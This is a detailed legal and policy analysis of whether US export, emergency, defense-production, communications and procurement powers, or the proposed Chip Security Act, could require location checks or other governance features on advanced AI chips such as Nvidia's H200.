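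It is unclear whether Commerce adopted any of the edits. The department defended the process as longstanding practice and said it had produced "a lengthy and robust set of licence conditions." Consulting applicants is a sensible way to write workable terms, and officials would almost certainly have to do it before requiring a location check. The problem here is that the companies commenting on the safeguards included those they were meant to restrain.

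Exporters delivered far fewer chips than their licenses allowed. Nvidia told investors that a license granted in February allowed only "small amounts" for specific customers, according to teiss' *Nvidia gets Beijing's nod for H200 chip sales*. The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms* reports that by May about ten Chinese companies had clearance to buy chips, and each license allowed up to 75,000, but no company had received any. Beijing had told its technology companies to wait.

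Between December 2025 and May 2026, the US approved exports to China of 879,000 H200s and comparable AMD chips, out of 3.4 million that companies had requested, according to the House committee's count, reported in Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. Shipping all the approved chips within the 50% cap would have required US sales of nearly 1.8 million. Kessler told the committee in July that shipments had begun but were very few, and Nvidia has since stopped shipping H200s to China.

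So there has been little chance to see how well the conditions work, but one report is discouraging. Reuters reported, in a story carried by Khaleej Times, that a Chinese university with close military ties bought H200s in October 2026 despite being on a US export blacklist. Vetting can fail if a buyer lies or a reseller ignores warning signs. A location check would not have caught this case either, because a chip licensed for one Chinese customer can move to another a few kilometers away without a suspicious change in its distance from a landmark server.

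### Payments in return for permission

In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD also agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from selling the H20 and AMD's comparable MI308 to China. Export Compliance Daily's *US Cut of Chip Export Revenue to China Raises Legal Questions* (2025) reports that Trump said he had first asked for 20%, and that he wanted payment "because I'm giving you a release" from the restrictions. Some BIS lawyers learned of the deal from the news. Nvidia thought it might earn $2 billion to $5 billion a quarter from the H20, so it would have owed the government $300 million to $750 million a quarter. But the deal never took effect, according to Observer.

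The first obstacle was ECRA's ban on fees for the "submission, processing, or consideration" of a license application. Kendler, who had left government by then, thought the legal authority was unclear even if the payments were side deals outside the licensing process. A BIS official said the licenses did not mention the payment, so the government could argue that it was a voluntary contract, not a fee. It could also argue that a share of later sales is not a charge for considering an application. Both arguments are difficult to make because Trump described the payment as the price of the permission.

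The Constitution's Export Clause is a further obstacle. It provides that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State," and the Supreme Court enforces it strictly. In *United States v. IBM* (1996), the Court barred a federal tax on insurance for exported goods, even though the same tax applied to other insurance. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), it struck down a harbor charge of 0.125% of the value of exported cargo. The Court rejected the government's argument that the charge was a fee for using the ports, reasoning that a cargo's value was a poor measure of how much a ship used them.

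A 15% share of revenue looks worse under that test, since it bears no relation to the cost of reviewing a license. The government's best defense is that the companies agreed to pay, but their agreement would not give it the legal authority to demand the money. Because they had agreed, Peter Harrell, a former National Security Council official, did not expect them to sue, though he thought other exporters eventually would if such fees became routine.

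For the H200, the administration raised its share to 25% and used a tariff to collect it instead. On January 14, 2026, the day before BIS's rule took effect, it imposed a 25% tariff on imported chips in the same performance range under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which covers imports that threaten national security. Chips for US data centers, research, startups and several other domestic uses are exempt, so the tariff falls mainly on chips that pass through the country on their way elsewhere. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, TSMC makes the H200s in Taiwan, Nvidia ships them to the United States for inspection, and the government collects the duty before they continue to China. BIS's rule supports this route because it offers case-by-case review only for exports from the United States.

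Collecting the money as an import duty under a different statute largely avoids ECRA's fee ban and reduces the constitutional problem, but doesn't eliminate it. The Constitution permits duties on imports, and a chip arriving from Taiwan is an import. But the Supreme Court explained in *Turpin v. Burgess* (1886) that the Export Clause also covers a charge imposed on goods because they are intended for export, and a tariff that exempts most chips staying in the country comes close to that. A challenger would point to the duty's effect, while the government would point to its form and to the separate national security finding behind it. The government has a respectable argument for the duty, which it lacked for a direct cut of export revenue.

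Neither prohibition applies to a governance feature. A company that adds a location check spends money on its own product and pays nothing to the government. Similarly, the January rule has exporters hire private laboratories for its required tests instead of paying BIS. No statute or constitutional clause expressly forbids requiring a feature, so such a condition would be easier to defend than the 15% deal. The deal also showed that a company may readily accept a legally doubtful demand when it needs permission to sell. The government might negotiate for a feature in the same way, without establishing that it had the power to order one.

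### Nvidia's own tracking requirement

In 2025, Nvidia told congressional staff that it could not meet a proposed requirement to locate its chips, because doing so would take entirely new technology and would be easy to fool, former staff members told Semafor, according to Freedom Bunker. By December of that year, Nvidia had introduced Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service that can show where a customer's chips are and is now spreading through data centers.

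Jacobs explains in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that the company's software only monitors chips and cannot switch them off or change how they behave. At first, operators could decline to install it.

Nvidia has since made enrollment harder to decline. In November 2026 it began requiring it of cloud companies in Southeast Asia that wanted to become official Nvidia partners, who get preferred access to chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. The wider requirement of November 30 applies to "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States. Its stated purpose is to supply evidence for BIS audits, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*. Nvidia will also continue to inspect customers'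 sites.

This partly answers Estevez's doubt from 2024, because the technology works well enough for Nvidia to require it of customers, though monitoring customers is easier than catching a determined smuggler. Coverage is also still small, at a little over 100,000 data-center chips monitored by Fleet Intelligence. By comparison, Bloomberg found that Nvidia's disclosures to the government about a single buyer, the Singapore company Megaspeed, were about 50,000 chips short, according to Freedom Bunker.

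The H200 can run the software but not its strongest check, attestation, in which a chip uses its built-in key to prove that it is genuine. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* lists the H200's generation, Hopper, among the supported chips. The service offers attestation only for the later Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. If BIS wanted attested location reports from H200s, Nvidia would first have to extend attestation to them.

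Nvidia enforces the requirement through its control of chip supply. A neocloud that removes the software may lose access to new chips, but it breaks no federal rule unless BIS has made the software a condition of a license or an exemption. BIS could quickly add that condition for customers who already run the software. Under its November 2026 rule on foreign data centers, BIS asks suppliers for reports, and a location record from Fleet Intelligence would fit naturally in them.

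## The view that emergency, defense and purchasing powers could cover chips used at home

Export law gives BIS little control over a chip that Nvidia sells to a data center in Ohio. Officials who wanted a governance feature on that chip could look to statutes on defense production, national emergencies, communications and federal spending. Several of these powers are broad, but Congress wrote them to speed up production, cut off foreign dealings or prevent radio interference, and they are poorly suited to regulating chip design. They are more useful for making companies report on their chips, or for setting terms on chips the government pays for, than for requiring a feature in every chip.

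### The Defense Production Act in December 2026

Congress passed the Defense Production Act (DPA) in 1950, early in the Korean War. It had seven titles, but in 1953 Congress let four of them expire, including the one that covered requisitioning property, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. Of the three that remain, Title I lets the President put defense orders ahead of civilian ones and allocate goods, and Title III allows subsidies for production. Title VII includes a power to collect information.

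All three rely on a definition of "national defense" that Congress has repeatedly widened. Besides military programs, it now covers energy production, homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure, as the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains. AI chips would probably qualify, since the armed forces and the operators of critical infrastructure both use them.

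The act is in force, but most of it expires on December 11, 2026. President Trump signed a stopgap spending law in early September that extended the government's defense production authority, according to The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026). The provision, in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), changes only the expiry date, which was previously September 30.

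The House version of the annual defense bill would renew the DPA through 2031, according to Defense Daily's *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY ‘27 NDAA*, but it is not yet law. Another short extension is possible. Representative Joe Courtney, a Connecticut Democrat, expects Congress to continue stopgap funding into March, according to Defense Daily's *Courtney Sees CR Extending Into March With Defense Increase Over FY ‘26*.

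The act last lapsed in October and November 2025. During a lapse, agencies cannot issue new priority-rated contracts, as the law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act lapse effects on rated contracts and orders* explains. Four sections never expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). They include the section on voluntary agreements between companies, but not the one on collecting information. Chip designers plan years ahead, so a law that Congress has lately renewed for a few months at a time is a poor basis for a lasting requirement.

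### Priority orders and allocations

Title I has the wording in the DPA that best supports a mandate. Section 101 lets the President allocate "materials, services, and facilities," and do so "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary for the national defense. If advanced AI chips were scarce and the military needed them, he could decide which buyers got them and limit supply to data centers that accepted location checks. He might also reserve capacity at TSMC's Arizona plants for designers whose chips had the feature. LawAI describes a similar possibility, in which the government would allocate chips only to companies that met BIS licensing requirements.

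To control the civilian market in this way, the President must make two findings, according to the Congressional Research Service. The first is that the material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defense. The second is that the government cannot otherwise meet defense needs without seriously disrupting civilian supply. Because both findings concern shortages, evidence that smugglers were taking chips to China would not satisfy them. If chips became plentiful, the President would lose the power even if smuggling got worse.

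Past practice doesn't support this view either. According to LawAI, no President has used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War, and the Biden administration did not use it even during the COVID-19 pandemic. Agencies use the priority power more often, but to get goods delivered sooner. In 2020 the government gave General Motors, which did not normally make ventilators, a $489 million priority contract for 30,000 of them.

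That contract suggests the Pentagon could order chips with a location check and require Nvidia to fill the order first. A willful refusal would be a crime. But the Commerce Department's regulations ordinarily let a supplier reject a priority order for an item it does not supply, and Nvidia could argue that a chip with new circuits is such an item. It would have more trouble refusing to include a software feature it already offers. The order would cover only the chips the Pentagon bought, and Nvidia could sell everyone else the ordinary version.

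Congress may also narrow Title I. The DPA Modernization Act, which a House committee approved 41–0 in April 2026, would let the President use the priority power only to address a declared national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency. This limit might not be much of an obstacle, because Presidents declare national emergencies readily. President Biden declared one in 2023 over China's progress in semiconductors and AI.

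### Subsidies and reports under the Defense Production Act

Title III lets the government fund production that the national defense needs, through loans, purchases and purchase commitments. The government could help pay for tamper-resistant chips and require recipients of the money to include particular features. It has already used the title for chip manufacturing. LawAI notes that in March 2023 President Biden authorized spending on printed circuit boards and on advanced packaging, the stage when manufacturers join chips together and connect them to the rest of the device.

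The government has also used Title III to buy shares. In July 2025 the rare-earth miner MP Materials announced that the Defense Department would buy $400 million of its preferred stock, which would make the department its largest shareholder. The Congressional Research Service notes that the statute does not expressly authorize equity investments. If the government owned part of a chip designer, it could press the company to add governance features without issuing a rule.

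However, the designer would first have to want the money. The DPA fund can carry over no more than $750 million in uncommitted money from one year to the next, less than Nvidia once expected to earn from the H20 in a single quarter. Title III also limits its incentives to businesses in the United States, Canada and, in some circumstances, Britain and Australia, which excludes TSMC's plants in Taiwan. Other industries compete for the funds. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports that the latest money went to a natural gas pipeline.

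Section 705, in Title VII, is more promising for usage reporting. It lets the President obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" when he needs it to administer or enforce the DPA. BIS has mostly used this power to survey industries that matter to defense, including for a review of information technology supply chains that it finished in 2022.

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI went much further. It directed Commerce to make developers of the most powerful AI models report on their training, security and safety tests. It also covered hardware. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report where it was and how much computing power it had. The initial threshold was 10²⁰ operations per second in one data center with fast internal links. At the H100's speed on 16-bit numbers, that comes to:

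10²⁰ ÷ (989 × 10¹² operations per second per chip) ≈ 101,000 chips

The reporting requirement in Executive Order 14110 is the closest federal precedent for collecting the location of AI chips inside the United States. It covered only the very largest data centers, whose owners could have reported from their own records without any new function on the chip. BIS proposed a rule requiring regular reports in September 2024, but President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before the rule was final.

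Nobody had sued over the order's use of the DPA when LawAI published its memo in 2024. Critics said the act was about producing goods, not restricting them. LawAI considered that objection legally dubious but found the order unusual in two ways. The order demanded reports indefinitely, whereas earlier surveys had captured an industry at one moment, and it used section 705 aggressively in peacetime. President George H. W. Bush had warned in 1992 that even peacetime surveys of industry could intrude on the lives of business owners and workers.

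Section 705 also lets the President require companies to keep records. A supporter of on-chip features could argue that if only a tamper-resistant meter can produce a trustworthy record of chip use, the government can require the meter. That would stretch the section a long way, because a company can comply with an order to keep records by writing down what its existing equipment shows, and nothing in the section mentions changing the equipment. The penalty for refusing is also weak. The maximum fine is $10,000, less than the price of one advanced chip, though a willful refusal can also lead to a year in prison. The DPA Modernization Act would raise the fine to $100,000.

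The voluntary agreements in section 708 of the Defense Production Act are legally simpler. With the President's approval, competing companies can plan together for the national defense, and the section protects them with a defense against antitrust suits. Nvidia, AMD and the cloud companies could use such an agreement to choose a common way to check where chips are. President Trump invoked the section for munitions in June 2026, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*. Section 708 does not expire, so the agreement could continue even if the rest of the act lapsed. However, no company would have to join.

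### Emergency economic powers after the tariff decision

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), passed in 1977, is the basis for most US economic sanctions. The President must first declare a national emergency over an unusual threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad. He may then investigate, regulate, prohibit or "direct and compel" a wide range of transactions involving property in which a foreign country or its nationals have an interest. Commerce ran the export control system under IEEPA for most of the period from 1994 to 2018, so the act can support detailed licensing.

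The foreign interest is hard to find in a chip that an American company owns and uses in Ohio, but easier to find if the company rents computing power to foreigners. The 2023 AI order relied on IEEPA for rules on US cloud companies, and in January 2024 BIS proposed that they verify their foreign customers' identities and report any who might be training dangerous models. LawAI found this use of IEEPA much less controversial than the order's use of the DPA. However, it would not cover a cloud company that served only Americans.

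The government could cover more chips with an import ban than with the DPA. Most Nvidia chips come from Taiwan, so a ban on importing advanced chips without a location check would affect most new chips for American data centers. It would miss chips already in the country and any that TSMC made and packaged in Arizona. Nvidia might also take ownership of the chips before they left Taiwan, which could weaken the claim that a foreign party has an interest in them.

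An import rule would rely on the power in IEEPA to "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property. The Supreme Court interpreted those words in February 2026, when it held in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. President Trump had claimed that they let him tax any product from any country at any rate. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the words "cannot bear such weight," according to SCOTUSblog's *Supreme Court strikes down tariffs* (2026).

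Chief Justice Roberts's opinion for the Court, which five other justices joined, considered both the meaning of "regulate" and the words around it (Congressional Research Service, 2026). IEEPA gives the President a long list of specific powers that does not include imposing tariffs. When Congress has wanted to let a President impose tariffs, it has said so. Roberts added that no earlier President had found a tariff power in the act.

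IEEPA expressly lets the President prohibit imports, and a power to keep out all chips of a certain kind arguably includes a power to keep out those that lack a feature, such as a location check. Unlike a tariff, such a ban would raise no money. The Regulatory Review's *Trade Regulation by Emergency* (2026) describes the holding in *Learning Resources* as the narrow one that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. On that reading, the decision does not affect import bans.

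The Court's reasoning would still help a challenger. Product design is not on IEEPA's list either, and no President appears to have used the act to prescribe a feature for goods that Americans sell to one another. Three of the six justices in the majority also invoked the major questions doctrine. IEEPA limits the President to measures that deal with the declared threat, so the government would have to explain how checking a chip in Ohio deals with smuggling to China. Its best answer is that smugglers also buy chips in the United States, but most American owners do not plan to smuggle theirs.

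IEEPA also does not let the President control personal communications or "informational materials," such as books, films and news. In 2020 federal judges blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok partly for this reason. The exception should not prevent a location check on a chip, because a chip is equipment and the check does not stop anyone from sharing information. A digital license that shut down chips to keep an AI model from going abroad would be more vulnerable to a legal challenge. LawAI notes that courts have not settled whether model weights fall within the exception.

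### Rules on technology linked to foreign adversaries

IEEPA also underlies a set of Commerce Department rules on information and communications technology and services (ICTS), which stem from an executive order President Trump issued in 2019. The rules cover the installation and use of technology inside the United States as well as its import. Commerce can prohibit a transaction, or allow it on condition that the parties reduce the risk. A safeguard on a chip might be one such condition.

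Commerce must show that the technology poses an undue or unacceptable risk and that it has a link to a foreign adversary, such as China or Russia. The link exists if the technology was designed, developed, manufactured or supplied by a company that the adversary owns, controls or has legal power over. The rules require this link because the 2019 order declared an emergency over adversaries that exploit weaknesses in American networks, and because IEEPA requires a foreign interest in the property. A Chinese supplier provides both the foreign threat and the foreign interest.

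The connected-vehicle rule of January 2025 shows how much Commerce can do when it has that link. Modern cars exchange data with outside networks, and Commerce feared that China or Russia could use parts from their companies to collect data or take control of vehicles. The rule bars cars with certain Chinese- or Russian-linked software from the US market starting with model year 2027, and restricts the related communications hardware from model year 2030. Carmakers and importers must also file declarations that they comply. American carmakers therefore have to find out where their parts come from and sometimes redesign cars they sell at home.

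The rule forces carmakers to remove suspect parts, but it doesn't require a carmaker with trusted suppliers to add anything. Applied to AI hardware, the same approach could force a server maker to replace a Chinese network card, or perhaps to add safeguards if it kept the card. It would not cover an ordinary Nvidia chip designed in California and made by TSMC in Taiwan, because Taiwan is not a foreign adversary. If engineers in China had written some of the chip's firmware, Commerce might claim a link to China, but Nvidia could move that work elsewhere.

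Chinese AI chips clearly have the required link. But if the government considered a Huawei chip dangerous in an American data center, it would have more reason to ban the chip than to require a location check.

### Communications law

Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the President close or take over radio stations and some electronic devices during a war or a declared national emergency. It covers devices that emit electromagnetic radiation in a wide range of frequencies and could serve as navigational aids beyond five miles. All computers emit some radiation, and LawAI suggests that this definition could arguably include most of the servers and data centers used for AI.

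The navigation requirement makes that reading strained, because ships and aircraft don't navigate by a server's stray emissions. LawAI considers the power unlikely to be used and says that no President has ever used it. Closing a data center would also not add governance features to its chips. Another part of the section is closer to what a mandate would need, because it lets the President suspend or amend regulations on devices that emit radiation. The President could try to add a location check to those regulations for the length of an emergency, but a court would probably doubt that a 1934 law on radio covers the security of AI chips.

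The regulations in question are the Federal Communications Commission's (FCC) equipment authorization rules. Companies generally cannot market electronic equipment in the United States until they have shown that it meets FCC limits on radio emissions. This system is attractive for a mandate because it covers products made and sold domestically and applies before they are sold. Server makers already have to comply with it.

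However, Congress gave the FCC this power to prevent devices from interfering with radio communications. Adding a location check to a server would not reduce its interference. Congress added a security purpose in the Secure Equipment Act of 2021, which bars new authorizations for equipment on an FCC list of national security risks. The list began with equipment from Chinese companies such as Huawei and ZTE. Like the connected-vehicle rule, the Act excludes products, so the FCC could not readily use it to make a trusted American company add a feature.

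### Federal purchases and subsidies

The government has its clearest legal power over domestic chips when it is the customer. The Procurement Act of 1949 lets the President set policies for an "economical and efficient" purchasing system. Courts generally ask whether a presidential order under the Act has a reasonably close connection to that purpose, which LawAI calls a lenient standard. LawAI expects that courts would uphold an order that put AI safety terms in all AI-related federal contracts.

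Two appeals court decisions show how broadly the standard applies. In 1979 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld President Carter's requirement that contractors follow his wage and price guidelines, which could make government purchases cheaper. In 2022 the appeals court in Atlanta held that President Biden had probably exceeded the act by requiring contractors' employees to get vaccinated against COVID-19. A purchase term requiring a location check on chips that process agencies' data looks legally safer than either President's order, because the check is part of the product and agencies have an obvious interest in knowing where those chips are.

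Recent purchasing rules cover more than the product itself. In January 2026 President Trump restricted stock buybacks and dividends at defense contractors that perform poorly, as Mondaq's *Senate NDAA Provision Seeks To Restrict Defense Industry Stock Buybacks, Shareholder Dividends* describes. Congress has also banned the Pentagon from buying Chinese-made circuit boards and rare-earth magnets starting January 1, 2027, according to RealClearDefense's *Congress Must Keep China Out of Our Defense Supply Chains* (2026). Industry groups have spent years trying to delay or weaken the bans, the same article reports, so a supplier may fight a purchase term even when the government clearly has the power to set it.

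A contract term limited to the government's own chips would cover a small part of the market. Amazon, Microsoft and Google could put compliant chips in the data centers that serve federal agencies and ordinary ones everywhere else. To cover more, the government could require the feature in all of a contractor's data centers. LawAI also suggests barring contractors from dealing with companies that do not follow the terms, which would put pressure on Nvidia even if it sold nothing directly to an agency. LawAI calls this novel and aggressive but thinks it would probably survive in court.

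That prediction is less certain after the vaccine case. The connection to economical purchasing is strong for a chip that runs Pentagon software and weak for one that runs video recommendations. A contract term covering all the chips of the big cloud companies could reach a large share of the advanced chips in the country, but it would look much more like industry regulation, and a contractor could also argue that it was an unconstitutional condition.

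Subsidies under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 give the government similar leverage over manufacturers. Congress set aside $39 billion for chip factories and equipment, and recipients accepted conditions, including a ten-year limit on expanding advanced production in China. TSMC received an award of up to $6.6 billion for its Arizona plants. Commerce could ask for governance terms in a new award. However, LawAI notes that the President's authority to add his own conditions is less clear for grants than for purchases, because the Constitution gives the spending power to Congress.

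Commerce would need the recipient's consent to change awards already signed. That may be easier to get than expected, since Intel agreed in August 2025 to give the government a stake of about 10% in return for money that included its remaining CHIPS grants. The larger problem is that the subsidies went mainly to manufacturers, not to the designers who choose a chip's features. Even if TSMC promised to make AI chips in Arizona only if they had a required feature, Nvidia could order chips without it from TSMC's plants in Taiwan.

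### How the Institute for Law and AI ranks the powers

LawAI ranks eleven groups of existing powers by their likely usefulness for overseeing advanced AI. Emergency powers are third, after the DPA and export controls, though LawAI rates IEEPA far above section 606(c). Conditions on federal funding are fourth. The Federal Trade Commission's consumer protection powers are fifth, but they are of little use here because a data center chip that cannot report its location does not obviously harm consumers.

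LawAI's ranking covers the licensing of AI models as well as the tracking of hardware. It dates from 2024, when the government was using the DPA to demand reports from AI developers. That use has ended, and the act will expire within days unless Congress extends it. For the narrower task of getting a feature onto chips in American data centers, purchase terms look more dependable than the DPA, even though a company can turn down the government's business. An import ban under IEEPA could cover more chips but would carry much greater legal risk.

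LawAI also argues that a President should not normally create a program as large as a full oversight system without Congress. The memo's conclusion that full oversight needs new law does not rule out a location check on its own, which is a much smaller project. But each power in the table below either leaves out many domestic chips or does not clearly grant authority over their design.

| Power | Chips covered | Features it could support | Chief weakness |
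|---|---|---|---|
| DPA Title I | Chips in priority orders, or a scarce supply that the President allocates | Any feature in the order or the allocation terms | The findings concern shortages, and allocation has gone unused since the Cold War |
| DPA Title III | Chips from companies that take the money | Any feature the contract specifies, including new hardware | Companies can decline |
| DPA section 705 | Any chips in the United States, through their makers and owners | Usage and location reports | It compels information, with no clear power to change the chip |
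| IEEPA | Imported chips and those serving foreign customers | Location checks as a condition of import; customer reports | It needs a foreign interest and does not mention design |
| ICTS rules | Chips or servers with a foreign-adversary link | Safeguards as a condition of sale or use | Most Nvidia chips have no such link |
| Section 606(c) | Arguably servers and data centers, in an emergency | Shutdown or government control; perhaps temporary equipment rules | No President has used it, and the text concerns radio and navigation |
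| FCC equipment authorization | Most new electronic equipment for the US market | Limits on emissions; exclusion of listed suppliers | A governance feature has nothing to do with radio interference |
| Procurement terms | Chips that agencies buy or use, and perhaps contractors' other chips | Any feature reasonably connected to the purchase | Companies can decline, and wider terms are easier to challenge |
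| CHIPS Act awards | Chips from subsidized factories | Features that the factory's customers agree to design in | The money goes mainly to manufacturers, not designers |

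## The view that Congress must authorize the mandate: the Chip Security Act

Supporters of new legislation want Congress to grant the missing authority by statute, and the Chip Security Act comes closest to doing so. It would expressly allow the Commerce Department to require location checks on exported AI chips. However, its recent versions would let the department accept audits instead and would not apply to chips in the United States. The bill had not become law as of December 5, 2026.

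### The case for a specific statute

BIS has never tested the argument that ECRA lets it make a location check a license condition. If a statute required the Secretary of Commerce to impose the check, a chip company would have much less to dispute.

A statute could also cover shipments that need no license, such as ordinary sales to Germany or Japan. The bill would do this by applying to any covered chip that a company exports. For these sales, the requirement would be much closer to a true mandate.

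The Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), relies on a similar distinction. The office did not count new license terms as a mandate on companies, because applicants have no presumption of approval. It did count the bill's power to demand information from companies that need no license. The estimate dates from May 2026, when the AI Diffusion Rule still formally required licenses for most of the world. BIS has since rescinded that rule, so the bill would now impose new duties on many more unlicensed sales.

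Congress can also make a reluctant department act. BIS asked for ideas about on-chip features in 2023 and has still not required one. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* explains that Commerce can tighten or loosen export controls without consulting Congress. A later administration could drop a license condition as easily as an earlier one added it, but could not repeal a statute.

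Most of the bill's supporters argue from smuggling cases. The Washington Examiner's editorial *Pass the Chip Security Act* describes defendants who allegedly set up dummy servers in a warehouse and used hair dryers to remove and reattach labels. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), the committee's Republican chairman, Brian Mast, says the country needs confidence that exported chips "don't end up in the hands of the Chinese military." The smuggling cases are good evidence that labels and paperwork are easy to fake, but they don't show that BIS lacks the power to respond, since it could already require location checks for many of the riskiest destinations through licensing.

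### From the first bills to the defense package

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Senate version of the *Chip Security Act* (2025) on May 8, 2025. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the House version a week later. Its eight original sponsors were four Republicans and four Democrats. A draft rewrite of the act, dated July 15, contained many of the concessions that later versions kept.

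Huizenga also drafted the bill as an amendment to the fiscal 2026 defense authorization bill, in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*, but the proposal did not become law that year. Members often try to attach other bills to the annual defense bill because Congress nearly always passes it.

The bill gained momentum in March 2026. Prosecutors had just charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). A week later, on March 26, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised text by a vote of 42–0, according to Huizenga's office in *UNANIMOUS*.

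In late June, Huizenga offered another version as an amendment to the fiscal 2027 defense bill (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). The House passed its defense bill on July 22 (Gungor and Guldogan, *US House passes defense authorization bill*, 2026). The Senate had not begun debating its own bill, because a July 14 vote to start debate failed 50–46, short of the 60 votes most Senate business needs to go forward (MeriTalk, *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*).

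The two chambers negotiated the final package privately, so earlier versions don't establish what it contains. Eastland reports that Senate Banking Committee Chairman Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed on December 3 to include the Chip Security Act and two companion measures, the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act. People familiar with the talks told her that the three bills had changed very little.

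On the same day, Senate Majority Leader John Thune started the process for a vote on a shell bill, an empty bill into which leaders can insert an agreed text. Richman (2026), in *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*, quotes him as saying the text would have to come out that weekend. The bill would include stopgap funding for the government, which runs out on December 11, and possibly the defense bill and a farm bill.

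The text was still unpublished on December 4. Both chambers still have to pass it, and the President has to sign it. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century, so the Chip Security Act now has good odds of becoming law. The main threat is an unrelated dispute over whether the package should cut off money for the war with Iran, as some Democrats want.

### How the basic requirement loosened

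The table compares the four versions whose main terms are public.

| Term | May 2025 Senate bill | July 2025 draft | March 2026 committee text | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First deadline | 180 days | One year | One year | One year |
| What an exported chip needs | To be "outfitted with" mechanisms that implement location verification | To be "secured by" mechanisms that implement location verification | To be "secured by" a mechanism that enables reliable checks for diversion | The same, so far as consistent with Commerce's own recommendations |
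| Definition lists audits | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reports of suspected diversion | Required | Required | Required | Optional |
| Later mechanisms that Commerce finds appropriate | "Shall" require | "Shall" require | "May" require | "May" require |

The extension of the deadline from 180 days to a year has drawn the most criticism. Rehman, a blogger who supports the bill's aims, objects that even basic mechanisms might not be compulsory until December 2027. She also notes that Commerce could act before the deadline.

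The change in what the bill requires of the chip matters more legally. A chip "outfitted with" location verification has the feature in its software, firmware or hardware, while a chip "secured by" a mechanism could be an unmodified chip in a building that an auditor visits. The July 2025 draft still required location verification of some kind, but the March and June 2026 versions require only a reliable way to tell whether someone has illegally diverted the chip.

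Under the June amendment, Commerce must also begin an assessment on the day the bill becomes law and recommend mechanisms that are technically feasible and cost-effective and that preserve US technology leadership. The first requirement then applies only "to the extent consistent with" those recommendations. The March text, as Rehman quotes it, required verification "to the maximum extent practicable." Under the June wording, a Secretary who thought location checks too expensive could recommend audits and then require only audits.

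If the President signed the June text in December 2026, Commerce would have until July 2027 to send Congress its recommendations, until September to propose a rule and until December to issue the final rule. That would leave the department about three months to read comments on the proposal and finish the rule. The proposal would also have to explain how the rule would work in countries whose privacy laws restrict sending data abroad.

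All four versions limit the first requirement to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment. This rules out mechanisms that still need years of research, such as a tamper-resistant usage meter. Nvidia's decision to require foreign cloud companies to run Fleet Intelligence from November 30 helps Commerce under this standard, because it makes it much harder to argue that software location checks were infeasible in December 2026.

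### Audits and attestations in place of a feature

The June amendment defines a chip security mechanism as a software-, firmware- or hardware-enabled mechanism, or a physical one. It gives four examples:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site
- periodic attestations, or formal statements, that all the chips are accounted for
- location verification through a trusted landmark server, using secure software or firmware
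- any other mechanism, or combination, that can show with "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip to a destination of concern

Only the third necessarily involves a function on the chip. Supporters often describe the bill as stricter than it is. The advocacy group FDD Action, in its endorsement *H.R. 3447 / S. 1705, Chip Security Act* (2026), describes it as requiring advanced chip manufacturers to implement technical security measures. Senator Elizabeth Warren has described it as tagging every chip that leaves the country. Eastland describes a choice between location tracking and inventory monitoring, which is closer to the text.

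Commerce would choose the mechanism and could require different ones in different regions and from different companies. It could accept attestations only after finding that a company keeps continuous, secure control of the chips from operation through repair to disposal, a condition that suits large American cloud companies. Microsoft might therefore sign periodic statements about its data center in Malaysia, while a Malaysian company with the same chips might have to allow location checks on them.

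Rehman objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random or at short notice, so an operator could prepare for them, whereas nuclear inspections include surprise visits. An operator might use dummy servers, as in the smuggling case, because an auditor who counts boxes may count empty ones. A dummy could not sign a reply to a landmark server unless the smuggler had extracted a real chip's key, which is much harder than moving a label. Commerce could include surprise visits in its rule, but the June text would not require it to.

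These options weaken the bill as a mandate for on-chip features, but it would still be useful as legal authority. Under the bill, Commerce must require exported chips to have some mechanism from a list that includes location verification through software or firmware. No current statute names location checks, so the bill would give Commerce a statute to cite if its recommendations favored them.

### Later mechanisms

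The first rule would cover only techniques that already exist. Each version of the bill would have Commerce study stronger techniques that could be added, and then decide whether to require them.

The 2025 Senate bill gave Commerce one year for the study and up to two more to require whatever it found appropriate. It directed the department to examine "workload verification methods," which would check what a chip is computing, and ways to change how illegally acquired chips function. These roughly correspond to usage reporting and a remote off-switch. The June amendment names neither. Its study focuses on tampering and illegal diversion, though Commerce could examine any other method of preventing unauthorized use.

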